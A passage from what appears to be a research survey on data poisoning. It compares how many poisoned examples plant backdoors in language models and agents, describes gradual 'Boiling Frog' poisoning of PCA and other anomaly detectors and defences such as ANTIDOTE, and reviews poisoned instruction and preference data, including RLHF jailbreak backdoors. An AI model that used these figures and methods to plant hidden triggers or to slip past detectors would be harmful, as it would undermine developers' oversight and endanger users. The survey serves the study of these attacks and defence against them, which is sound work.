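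*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call, a command to another program. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it commonly worked from about 1,000. Too few poisoned examples failed even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. This is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes poison, because the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181.

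In those runs, clean data also kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. If there were more poison than clean data, the backdoor would no longer be hidden. The poison rate can therefore affect concealment even when the number of poisoned examples determines whether the attack works. The threshold is about ten times higher than the 50 to 90 examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A more complicated behaviour may need more poison, but the two experiments also used different models, training settings and definitions of success.

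### Why clean data dilutes some poison

The formula for the centroid detector suggests an explanation. Honest points pull the centre back because all points contribute to the same average. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, however, clean examples provide no direct evidence about what should follow it. To represent this, one can multiply the pull of honest points by a number λ between 0 and 1:

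expected new D = D + ν/n − (1 − ν)λD/n

For the centroid detector, λ is 1. If clean data has no effect on the planted behaviour, λ is 0 and the last term disappears. The expected displacement after i training points is then iν/n, and since iν is the expected number of attack points, only the poison count matters. For any λ above 0, the displacement eventually levels off at ν/((1 − ν)λ), so the poison rate matters again. This is only an analogy for language models, which are not centroids, but it shows how both rules can arise from the same process.

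Some older systems already worked this way for unusual inputs. If a word never occurs in legitimate mail, a few poisoned messages can make SpamBayes treat it as a strong sign of spam, no matter how many legitimate messages the filter has seen. Kearns and Li's theorem is consistent with this, because its error rate ε covers only inputs that normally occur. Errors on a trigger that never normally occurs don't raise ε, so a learner can contain a backdoor even when ε is close to zero.

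A linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results, is a clearer case. Suppose one feature is zero in every clean example. Its weight then has no effect on any clean prediction, so the clean data cannot determine what the weight should be. A poisoned example in which the feature is not zero can change that weight, however many clean examples there are. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) covers the extreme case of a single poisoned example. It also cites experiments in which one poisoned passage was enough to plant a backdoor in a retriever, a model that finds relevant documents.

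*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a more general result. It assumes that some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned data without error, and that training finds one. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for an error of at most ε_adv on backdoored inputs is then of the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε_adv

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a type of classifier can fit. The number of clean examples does not appear. For a large neural network, though, the VC dimension is so high that the formula gives no useful estimate. The result supports the idea that clean data need not dilute a backdoor, but it does not predict a figure like 250.

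*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) also gives some support. For a trigger of fixed strength, the attack works best if the trigger moves inputs in the direction where clean examples become rare fastest. The paper finds that a small poison rate leads to poor performance on backdoored inputs. This need not contradict the 250-document study, because in a training set of a given size, a lower rate means fewer poisoned examples, and the finding does not show whether the rate or the number matters.

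Broad damage should behave more like the centroid detector, because the poison affects predictions that clean text also trains. In the simplified learner of Halder and colleagues, the damage grows as a power of the poison rate when data is ample, so adding clean data weakens the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their experiments on language models do not separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the number of poisoned examples, because they compared different rates at the same training length, where the two rise together.

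### Poison without a trigger

Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences that had no trigger, which complicates the explanation. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a larger model with a tenth of a smaller model's poison rate sometimes received about as much poison. The table compares four such pairs before instruction tuning. The larger model in each pair was trained on about nine to eleven times as much clean text.

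| Poisoned tokens in each model | Shift in the smaller model | Shift in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | +9.5 points (65 million parameters) | +11.1 points (709 million) |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | +16.0 points (150 million) | +11.2 points (1.3 billion) |
| 2.6 million and 2.8 million | +18.6 points (65 million) | +17.6 points (709 million) |
| 6 million and 5.2 million | +20.1 points (150 million) | +18.7 points (1.3 billion) |

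Only the second pair shows a clear loss. For comparison, cutting the poison to a tenth in the 65-million-parameter model, with the same training length, reduced the shift from 9.5 to 3.0 points. Overall, the amount of poison predicts these shifts better than its rate does.

One possible reason is that clean text seldom compares Citroën with Renault, so even on an ordinary subject there can be little clean text to counteract the poison. Larger models may also have learned more from each poisoned example. These explanations can't be separated using the data because model size changed along with the amount of clean text. A useful follow-up experiment would plant a preference on a subject that clean text discusses constantly. If clean data dilutes poison only where the two overlap, the attacker should need far more poison for that subject.

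### What further clean training removes

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor. After planting the language switch in Pythia, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100 per cent, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In another run, with five batches of poison near the end of pretraining, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps.

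Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. These false responses quickly stopped during clean pretraining, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. This could help an attacker whose poison arrives early, because a backdoor is harder to discover when fewer strings set it off by accident.

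Fine-tuning on enough clean data removed backdoors almost completely. When Llama received all its poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, followed by 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate dropped to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training for the language-switching models by teaching them to answer German questions in English. It took 100 such examples to reduce the success rate to below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 to bring it close to zero for Pythia.

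The German questions did not contain the trigger, but they taught the model to avoid the planted response. Clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor without including its trigger. The planted command in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* may have survived so well partly because the clean training was not designed to discourage it. That paper cites Souly and colleagues as showing that pretraining poison survives instruction tuning and preference training, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess realistic later training and that their pretraining attack did not survive the simulated version.

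The erosion also matters for much larger training sets. In the centroid analogy, it corresponds to a small but nonzero λ. When 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through 260 billion tokens, one appears about every billion tokens. In a collection of 22 trillion tokens, one would appear about every 88 billion. If the effect of each document fades before the next arrives, 250 may no longer be enough. The decline in the Pythia experiments was slow, and the effect may fade less in larger models, so 250 might still be enough at that scale. But the evidence for a constant number comes from training sets less than a fiftieth of that size and models of at most 13 billion parameters.

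The planted behaviours were also simple. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching partly because they could measure both without further training. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

### Half a million poisoned tokens in three studies

Researchers have reported the amount of poison in documents, tokens and percentages, which makes their results look further apart than they are. The lowest poison rate in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 of 100 billion tokens. That is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The lowest rate that Graf and colleagues used on their largest model comes to about 520,000 tokens.

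| Study and model | Training tokens | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned items | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 420,000 | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger, measured before any later training |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 documents | Planted command for 1.4% of requests, after clean later training |
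| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | About 10,000 comments | Preference shift of 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 after |

Similar amounts of poisoned text have produced backdoors that range from reliable to barely measurable. The amount of poison alone cannot predict whether an attack will succeed, because the result also depends on what the poison trains the model to do and on the training that follows. The number of documents varied fortyfold for about the same number of tokens, so the figure of 250 documents does not apply to poisoning in general.

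The 1.4 per cent figure, about 14 of 1,000 requests, calls for particular caution because it comes from one training run with the rare trigger and counts a request as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 answers. Another single run used 20 times as much poison, 0.01 per cent, but produced the command for only 0.8 per cent of requests. The researchers attributed this reversal to chance. At 0.1 per cent poison, the corresponding run reached 20.0 per cent. None of these models produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so even the weak results probably reflect a real backdoor.

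All of these runs used a training set of 100 billion tokens, so lowering the poisoning rate also lowered the number of poisoned documents. The runs therefore do not show which of the two matters for agents. Separating them would require keeping the 2,500 poisoned documents and changing the amount of clean text.

### Larger models

Souly and colleagues found little difference between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters before any later training. They also cite fine-tuning experiments by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. The evidence on model size conflicts when clean training follows the poisoning. The larger agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* produced the planted command more often, whereas Graf and colleagues' larger models kept a smaller share of the planted preference.

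Differences in the amount of poison do not explain this, because all the agents received the same amount and Graf and colleagues' larger models received more than their smaller ones. Training length might have contributed. The smallest agent was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25, while Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40. A model with more parameters for the same text may have more room to store a rare rule, but neither study tested this.

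The two studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the same preference before and after instruction tuning, so they could calculate how much remained. The agents could hardly show their planted behaviour before instruction tuning, so their final success rates depend on how well they learned the rule, how much of it they kept and how reliably they could write a correct command. Larger models might do better at any of these.

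Among the agents, the rise in success with model size is clearest for the ordinary trigger. Across the three repeated runs, success ranged from 0.5 to 30.6 per cent in the smallest model, from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent in the middle one and from 87.9 to 96.7 per cent in the largest. For the rare trigger, average success rose from 2.1 per cent in the smallest model to 10.5 per cent in the largest. The ranges for the three models, from smallest to largest, were 0.0 to 3.6, 0.3 to 9.4 and 3.8 to 20.0 per cent, which overlap enough to leave some doubt about the trend.

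Most of the decline that Graf and colleagues found occurred in models smaller than any of the agents. At the highest poison rate, the shift after instruction tuning changed little between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, rising slightly with the most conspicuous poison format and falling slightly with the other two. A single answer on their test was worth about 1.7 points, so changes this small are weak evidence about the trend above 709 million parameters. The two studies' results therefore barely conflict for models of the same size.

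The kind of behaviour the poison teaches, either a rule tied to a trigger or a general preference, may still matter. To test this, researchers would have to give models with either kind of poison the same later training, using a fixed amount of poison and models from 65 million to at least 4 billion parameters. If the preference weakened as models grew while the triggered rule strengthened, the kind of behaviour would explain the conflict. If both followed the same trend, the cause would more likely be how the two teams trained their models.

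## Poison added gradually over repeated retraining

In most experiments on the amount of poison, all of it is added in one round of training. If a system keeps retraining, an attacker can instead spread the poison over several rounds. This can help the attacker because many detectors learn only from traffic that raised no alarm, so each dose of poison that gets through changes what the detector will accept in the next round.

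Suppose a centroid detector accepts points in a ball with centre 0 and radius 1, and an attacker wants it to accept a point at 1.5. At first the detector rejects that point and does not train on it. But it accepts and trains on points at 1.0, on the edge of the ball. Once enough of these have moved the centre to 0.1, the ball extends to 1.1, and the attacker can send points there. By repeating this step, the attacker can move the centre to 0.5, where the detector accepts the point at 1.5, without ever sending a point outside the ball as it stood at the time.

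The PCA detector differs because the operator retrains it from scratch each week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out any interval that the old detector flagged. Chaff from a month ago affects the current detector only by having distorted the detector that filtered the following week's data, so the attacker has to keep sending chaff.

### How chaff turns the learned directions

Rubinstein and colleagues first measured what a single week of chaff could do. PCA subtracts each link's average traffic before it looks for the directions of greatest variation, so a perfectly steady stream of chaff would achieve nothing. The amount has to vary:

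variance with chaff = variance of traffic + variance of chaff + 2 × covariance of traffic and chaff

The simpler of the two methods adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times, which contributes little more than the chaff's own variance. The better method adds more chaff when the link is already busy. This makes the covariance between chaff and traffic positive, so the same volume of chaff adds more variance. As variance grows along the target flow's links, the learned directions rotate towards those links.

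Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation on the same attacks, measures a flow's exposure by its residual rate, the amount by which the residual grows for each unit of flood traffic. If the ordinary residual is small, the detector raises an alarm roughly when

flood size × residual rate > √threshold

so halving the rate lets through a flood about twice as large. On clean traffic, 99 per cent of Abilene's flows had a median residual rate above 1. Two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles had such low rates that an attacker could flood them without any poisoning.

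The clean detector missed about 4 per cent of floods on average. Chaff that raised the average traffic on the target's links by 4 per cent doubled the miss rate, and a 10 per cent rise increased it to 24 per cent, or 28 per cent according to Nelson. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38 per cent with the same 10 per cent of chaff, and to about 90 per cent with 30 per cent, although that much chaff would probably attract attention. With 20 per cent chaff, the detector's trade-off between misses and false alarms was little better than random guessing at any threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues found that giving PCA more normal directions did not help.

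### The Boiling Frog attack

The gradual version is named after the folk tale of the frog that stays in a pot because the water heats slowly. The attacker begins with a little chaff and increases the traffic on the target's links by a fixed percentage each week. After three weeks at 5 per cent weekly growth, the detector missed half of all floods; at 15 per cent, it missed more than 70 per cent. Growth of 1 or 2 per cent took many weeks to do similar damage.

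Nelson also found that the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff under the three slower schedules. Under the fastest, it rejected a large share at first, but within about a month the rate had fallen to the same level. By then the accepted chaff had distorted the detector too much for it to detect the rest.

To make the detector miss 50 per cent of attacks after a single week of poisoning, an attacker needed to raise traffic by roughly 18 per cent. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the gradual attack as needing significantly less chaff (the junk traffic an attacker adds) but a moderately longer campaign. The size of the reduction depends on how the chaff is counted. If three weekly increases of 5 per cent compound, the links carry about 16 per cent more traffic by the third week, which is not far below 18. On that reading, the main advantage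 of the gradual attack is that traffic never rises by more than 5 per cent from one week to the next, so a filter that looks for short bursts of poison could easily miss it.

All the multi-week results come from synthetic traffic. Nelson had six months of real Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed poorly even without poisoning. Nelson therefore fitted regular cycles to the real flows, added random noise and occasional surges, and generated weeks of traffic with the same general pattern. Steady traffic is the easiest case for PCA, so Nelson argues that a detector that fails on it could also fail on a real network.

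This is a fair argument that gradual poisoning can work, but the synthetic results are a poor guide to how quickly it would work in practice. On a real network, legitimate changes in traffic might hide the attacker's slow increase or outweigh it. The comparison with 18 per cent is also rough, because the one-week figure comes from real traffic. An attacker may not need to poison a detector that already performs poorly.

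### ANTIDOTE

Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, built a detector that still learns a few normal directions but measures spread in a way that extreme values hardly affect. Apart from a constant factor, this measure is the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

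The measurements 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.6 and a MAD of 1. If chaff raises the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40, while the MAD remains 1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which the MAD is largest. No simple formula gives these directions, so it tries many angles and gradually narrows its search.

ANTIDOTE also sets the threshold differently. The original detector assumes that residuals roughly follow a bell curve, but real residuals include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. ANTIDOTE uses a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more common, and estimates its centre and spread from medians. Nelson found that the new directions needed the new threshold, because with the old one the detector would have flagged too much normal traffic.

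On clean data, ANTIDOTE worked nearly as well as PCA. After a week of the same volume of chaff, it missed about half as many floods as PCA. The all-knowing attacker's chaff, which had done the most damage to PCA, did the least to ANTIDOTE, though Nelson notes that this chaff was tailored to PCA. Chaff added in fixed amounts at random times kept more of its effect. It shifts about half of the measurements by the same amount, and a method based on medians cannot easily separate the shifted half from the rest.

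ANTIDOTE handled the gradual attacks best when the attacker increased the chaff quickly. When the chaff grew by 5 or 15 per cent a week, misses rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the detector rejected more and more of it. When it grew by 1 or 2 per cent a week, misses kept rising slowly but were still below 20 per cent after ten weeks. By then, PCA was missing more than half of the floods at 2 per cent growth. Nelson leaves open how well ANTIDOTE would withstand an attack designed against it.

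### Limited and unlimited memory

ANTIDOTE changes how a detector summarises its data. How long the detector keeps that data matters too, as Kloft and Laskov showed for the centroid detector. With unlimited memory, the number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the displacement. If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of n points and replaces an average one each time, an attacker who supplies all the new data achieves, after i points, a displacement in radii of

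D = i / n

The table compares the two for a detector that starts with 1,000 clean points.

| Displacement, in radii | Attack points needed, unlimited memory | Attack points needed, window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At least 650 | 500 |
| 1 | At least 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | At least 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 | At least 147,000 | 5,000 |

For a small displacement, memory makes little difference. For a large one, it can decide whether an attack is feasible.

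Kloft and Laskov also asked whether a detector with a fixed window would be harder to poison if the point to discard were chosen carefully. Discarding the oldest point or a random one gives a similar linear result. They expected discarding the stored point nearest to the new one to work better, since that keeps the remaining points varied. In simulations with a window of 100 points, the centre's movement was still linear, and it was faster with more dimensions. With many dimensions, this rule was even less secure than replacing an average point.

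A larger window slows the attack, but it also makes the detector adapt more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. If an attacker supplies only a share ν of the traffic, the expected displacement is still limited to ν/(1 − ν).

### Gradual attacks on other systems

In 2009, another group of researchers used the same idea against network coordinate systems. These systems give each computer a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two computers predicts how long a message between them will take. A popular file-sharing program used one. Earlier attackers could simply report false information, so defenders began rejecting reports that looked like outliers. An attack called frog-boiling got past those defences and disrupted the coordinates more than previously known attacks had. The researchers concluded that outlier detection alone could not secure such a system.

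Some detectors have resisted gradual poisoning much better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied industrial plant detectors that use autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs too much from the input. The attacker controls a sensor and might, for example, report a low water level so that a full tank overflows. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker moves the false readings towards the planned attack in steps small enough to avoid one.

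Kravchik and Shabtai assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector, including its training schedule. They used ten recorded attacks on a small water-treatment plant built for research. Most involved readings far outside the normal range, so they also tried weaker versions. Poisoning succeeded for only four of the ten attacks, and only in weakened form. One of the four needed no poison, because the weakened attack was already too small to raise an alarm. Halving the alarm threshold stopped that one, and adding two related sensors to the detector stopped the other three.

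They suggest two reasons for this resistance. Physical laws tie the sensors' readings together, so a false water level also has to agree with the flow into the tank. The network was also small, which made it hard to change its response to the attack without causing false alarms on normal data. Keeping old training data may have helped as well. In the main experiments, the detector added each new batch to the data it already had, and the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. In tests on artificial signals, the largest successful attacks needed more poisoned samples than there were clean ones. When the researchers instead drew a fixed-size sample from the old and new data, the overall findings stayed the same.

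The resistance has limits. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended this work to more data and a simulated chemical plant, and reported that the same kinds of attack could be effective. They also point out that a working plant reacts to false readings, and that this reaction, which recorded data cannot show, may expose the poison or weaken the attack.

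### Continued pretraining on false facts

Large models could drift in the same way only if developers trained repeatedly on new data, the attacker contributed to several rounds, and each model influenced the next one's training data. Experiments that combine all three conditions are hard to find. The closest ones from 2025 and 2026 each test only part of this combination.

Developers sometimes update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether false statements in that text could replace facts the model already knew. They trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, in styles ranging from news to social media. Some statements were true and others were plausible but false, such as that Marseille is the capital of France.

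When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent the figure was 27 to 33 per cent, and at 90 per cent or more it exceeded 55 per cent. The models' answers changed more on well-known, concrete facts than on specialised ones. The poison rate and the number of false statements rose together, so these results do not show which of them mattered.

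The timing of the changes matters more for gradual poisoning. The models' preferences stayed stable for long periods and then switched quickly to the false answer. With only false statements, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. An intrusion detector's centroid moves a little with every accepted point, so an operator could in principle watch it drift. But a developer who tested a language model after each update might see nothing unusual until an answer had changed.

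However, the experiment did not involve a gradual attack. Each model received a constant share of false statements in a single run, and no earlier version of the model filtered them. The training text also contained only statements about the chosen facts, which would make up a small part of the text in a real update.

### Poison divided between training stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, came closer to showing how earlier poisoning can help later poisoning succeed. They used the same trigger to poison both the instruction examples and the preference data that followed, aiming to make models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters obey harmful requests.

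In one set of tests, they poisoned about 23 (0.5 per cent) of the 4,500 instruction examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Clean preference training then reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. But when they also reversed 1 per cent of the judgements used for direct preference optimization, the success rate approached 100 per cent. For the smallest model, they had to poison 2 per cent of the preference data to achieve this if they poisoned nothing else. Splitting a total of 1.5 per cent between the two stages also produced a high success rate faster than putting it all into the preference data. The two stages use different datasets, though, so equal percentages do not mean equal numbers of poisoned examples.

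The result was more striking when training used a reward model. Clean training again removed the backdoor that the instruction examples had planted, and poisoning only the reward model's data had little effect even at 5 per cent, but poisoning both the examples and the reward data worked. This is probably because training with a reward model uses the language model's own answers. A poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model sometimes produces one, and the earlier poison makes that more likely.

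This resembles a detector whose first dose of chaff makes it more likely to accept the next. But Sanderson and colleagues poisoned two successive stages of one training process. They did not retrain a model repeatedly or increase the dose each time. Their experiments therefore show that separate doses can reinforce each other, but not that a long series of small doses would keep doing so.

### Clean updates after a single dose

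An attacker may not need to poison later updates if the original poison survives them. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) studies planted behaviour that lies dormant in a released model. Without a defence, the behaviour was highly active throughout three successive rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks. In a test with a longer first round of 3,000 steps, it appeared in 72 per cent of cases. A defence reduced this rate to zero by using the released model's safe behaviour to identify and penalise harmful changes. The defended model wrongly refused 5.2 per cent of harmless requests.

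*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning have similarly persistent effects. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a poisoned set for three passes, then on an equal amount of new clean data for three more. The attack still worked, and it also worked when they mixed the new data with the original set.

Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor nearly disappeared after clean preference training, perhaps because that data directly trained the model against obeying harmful requests. The clean data in *Thought-Transfer* consisted of more reasoning examples, which probably did little to undo what the model had learned. Updates on unrelated subjects may therefore leave poison in place for a long time, even if every new example is clean.

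### Crawls, conversations and model output

A poisoned page that stays online can enter one crawl after another, and an attacker can add more pages between crawls. But if a developer trains each new model from scratch and applies the same fixed filter, earlier poison does not help later poison pass the filter. It would help if the developer trained the filter on pages that had passed previously, or used the previous model to select new pages. The poisoned model would then distort the selection of new training data, as the poisoned PCA detector did when it filtered the next week's traffic. None of the experiments above tests this analogy.

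User conversations offer a more direct route for gradual poisoning. A chatbot's answers influence what people write next and which answers they can rate. A single round of feedback can influence a model, and an attacker could in principle return after each update to reward answers slightly closer to the one they want. The reward-model result makes this plausible, but a convincing test would have to run over many updates, include ratings from honest users, and compare poison added in slowly increasing amounts with the same total added at once.

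Developers also train new models on text written by older ones. A poisoned model could pass on a general preference this way, because the preference might show in many ordinary answers. A backdoor would probably be harder to pass on, because the older model would behave normally unless the requests used to generate the text happened to contain the trigger.

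## Poisoned instruction and preference data

A web page is one of billions in a language model's training data, while an instruction example or preference judgement is one of far fewer. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that the usual instruction sets are small compared with pretraining data. Instruction sets also teach the model directly how to respond to a request, whereas web text mostly teaches it which text tends to come next.

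Developers can check such small sets more closely than web pages, but many contributors are still strangers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, point to a public instruction collection that invited anyone to submit tasks, and to OpenAI's use of its customers' prompts. Preference judgements come from hired raters and sometimes from ordinary users.

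### A hundred instruction examples

Wan and colleagues tested whether poisoning a few training tasks would also affect tasks the attacker had never touched. They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. The models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. To five of the datasets, the researchers added negative texts that mentioned James Bond, an arbitrary trigger, and labelled those texts positive.

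With 100 such examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8 per cent of negative texts about James Bond, averaged over 13 datasets that it had not trained on. Its accuracy on other texts did not suffer. The attack also worked with correctly labelled examples if the attacker chose positive texts that a model was likely to misclassify as negative. The error rate was then 55.6 per cent with 100 examples and 77.6 per cent with 400. Newsome and colleagues' "delusive" adversary had misled Polygraph in much the same way, with worm samples that the defender labelled correctly.

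The number of passes over the data also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter model learned the ordinary task sooner than the planted error, which it made 21.4 per cent of the time after two passes and 92.8 per cent after ten.

In a more ambitious attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at every task whenever the trigger appeared, using 756 training tasks and 119 new ones for testing. The poisoned examples gave the trigger phrase as the answer, but the models did not learn to repeat it and often wrote a single character or nothing. The number of tasks poisoned mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points when the trigger appeared, barely more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost. When the researchers divided the same number of examples among 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

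Wan and colleagues' experiments give mixed support to their warning that larger models are easier to poison. In the first experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model made the planted error more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second, the smallest model lost 36.9 points, while the largest lost 25.0.

### Ten examples of one task

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, used no trigger. Their poison targets a whole task, such as writing a poem from a title, and makes the model include a chosen word in every answer. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and trained 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mix, trying 16 versions of the attack on each.

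On the poem task, the word appeared in 38.8 per cent of answers on average. The most successful of the 16 designs exceeded 70 per cent in 11 of the 12 models, but the average is a better guide to what an attacker could expect without testing. On two other writing tasks, the averages were 22.0 and 12.3 per cent. The word appeared in fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks, and model size made no significant difference.

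Some models learned a general rule from the poisoned examples, not just specific words. In one version, the ten poisoned examples mentioned seven different years, but the trained models used 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the poison. With people's names, however, the models mostly repeated the few they had seen.

Ten examples is very few, but the study's design favoured the attacker. The clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so every poem-writing example in the training set was poisoned. The attack would have been harder if the set had already contained a few hundred clean poem-writing examples, but the study does not measure how much harder.

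The training method also made a large difference. Most of the runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. When Sun and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, average attack success dropped from 43.1 to 4.7 per cent. They suggest that the poison has more influence when training is confined to fewer parameters. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, and Souly and colleagues had found that the learning rate strongly affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of parameters trained.

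### From a rater's choice to the finished model

Preference poisoning through a reward model has further to travel. The reward model gives each answer a score r and treats the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If A scores two points more than B, the predicted probability is 88 per cent. A dishonest choice pushes both scores the wrong way.

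The language model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved and β sets the size of the penalty. The attacker has no hand in this step, because the reward model does the judging.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) measured how much poison gets through each step. The attacker is a rater who also writes the requests, as raters did in the public dataset the study used. The attacker adds a trigger word to harmful requests and always picks the more harmful answer. If the attack succeeds, anyone who knows the word can add it to any request and get the model to comply.

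They simulated this by adding the trigger to some of the dataset's requests and reversing the raters' choices for those requests. The table shows how often the reward models gave the safer answer the higher score when a test request contained the trigger. A figure below 50 per cent means that the reward model usually favoured the harmful answer.

| Poison rate | Reversed comparisons | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
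|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | About 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | About 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | About 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning half a per cent of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy on requests without the trigger stayed the same even when 10 per cent were poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the attack. The finished language model was much more resistant, and the backdoor appeared in it only when about 5 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned. A narrower attack, limited to requests about murder, worked at 3 per cent but carried over poorly to other subjects.

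Rando and Tramèr think that poisoning 5 per cent of the data is probably impractical for a real attacker. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback resists poison because it must already cope with raters who often disagree. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may also help, since a safe starting model seldom writes the answers that the poisoned reward model favours.

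Even the 5 per cent figure may make the attack look easier than it is. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned conversations into the earlier instruction tuning. They write that the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5 per cent of the reward data achieved almost nothing when the instruction examples were clean. The two teams used different models and training settings, so one result does not refute the other. Both assumed that the attacker's requests, including the trigger, would reappear during reinforcement learning. A developer who used new requests at that stage would give the model fewer chances to learn the backdoor.

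### Comparisons that train the model directly

Direct preference optimization removes the step that protected Rando and Tramèr's models. In place of the score r(A), it uses

β × log (probability of A now / probability of A at the start)

A reversed comparison therefore makes the harmful answer more probable relative to the safe one, even if the model would never have written the harmful answer itself. This probably explains why Sanderson and colleagues could plant a backdoor by poisoning the comparisons alone. Poisoning the comparisons, which are used later in training, also had more effect than poisoning the instruction examples. When they raised the poisoned share of the instruction examples from 0.5 to 2 per cent but halved that of the comparisons from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the success rate fell from 100 to 60.8 per cent.

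Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, applied one set of attacks to 22 models trained this way. In the main test they poisoned 3 per cent of the comparisons, so that a common question at the end of a request would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks. The increase in mentions, averaged over four subjects, ranged from 0.7 percentage points in one model to 81.9 in another. Model size did not explain the differences, since vulnerability generally grew with size in one family of models and shrank in another.

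The choice of trigger mattered just as much. At a poison rate of 3 per cent, an 8-billion-parameter model mentioned Tesla 5.6 percentage points more often when the trigger was the common question, and more than 90 points more often when it was a phrase that made no sense in context. Models also responded to triggers they had not seen in training. Those poisoned to give unhelpful answers to requests dated 2024 or 2025 were about as unhelpful for requests dated 2026.

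Fu and colleagues report that the logarithm of the number of mentions rises in a straight line with the poison rate, and conclude that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. Their equations point the other way. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share f of answers that mention Tesla at poison rate r is given by

log f = 153.99r − 7.36

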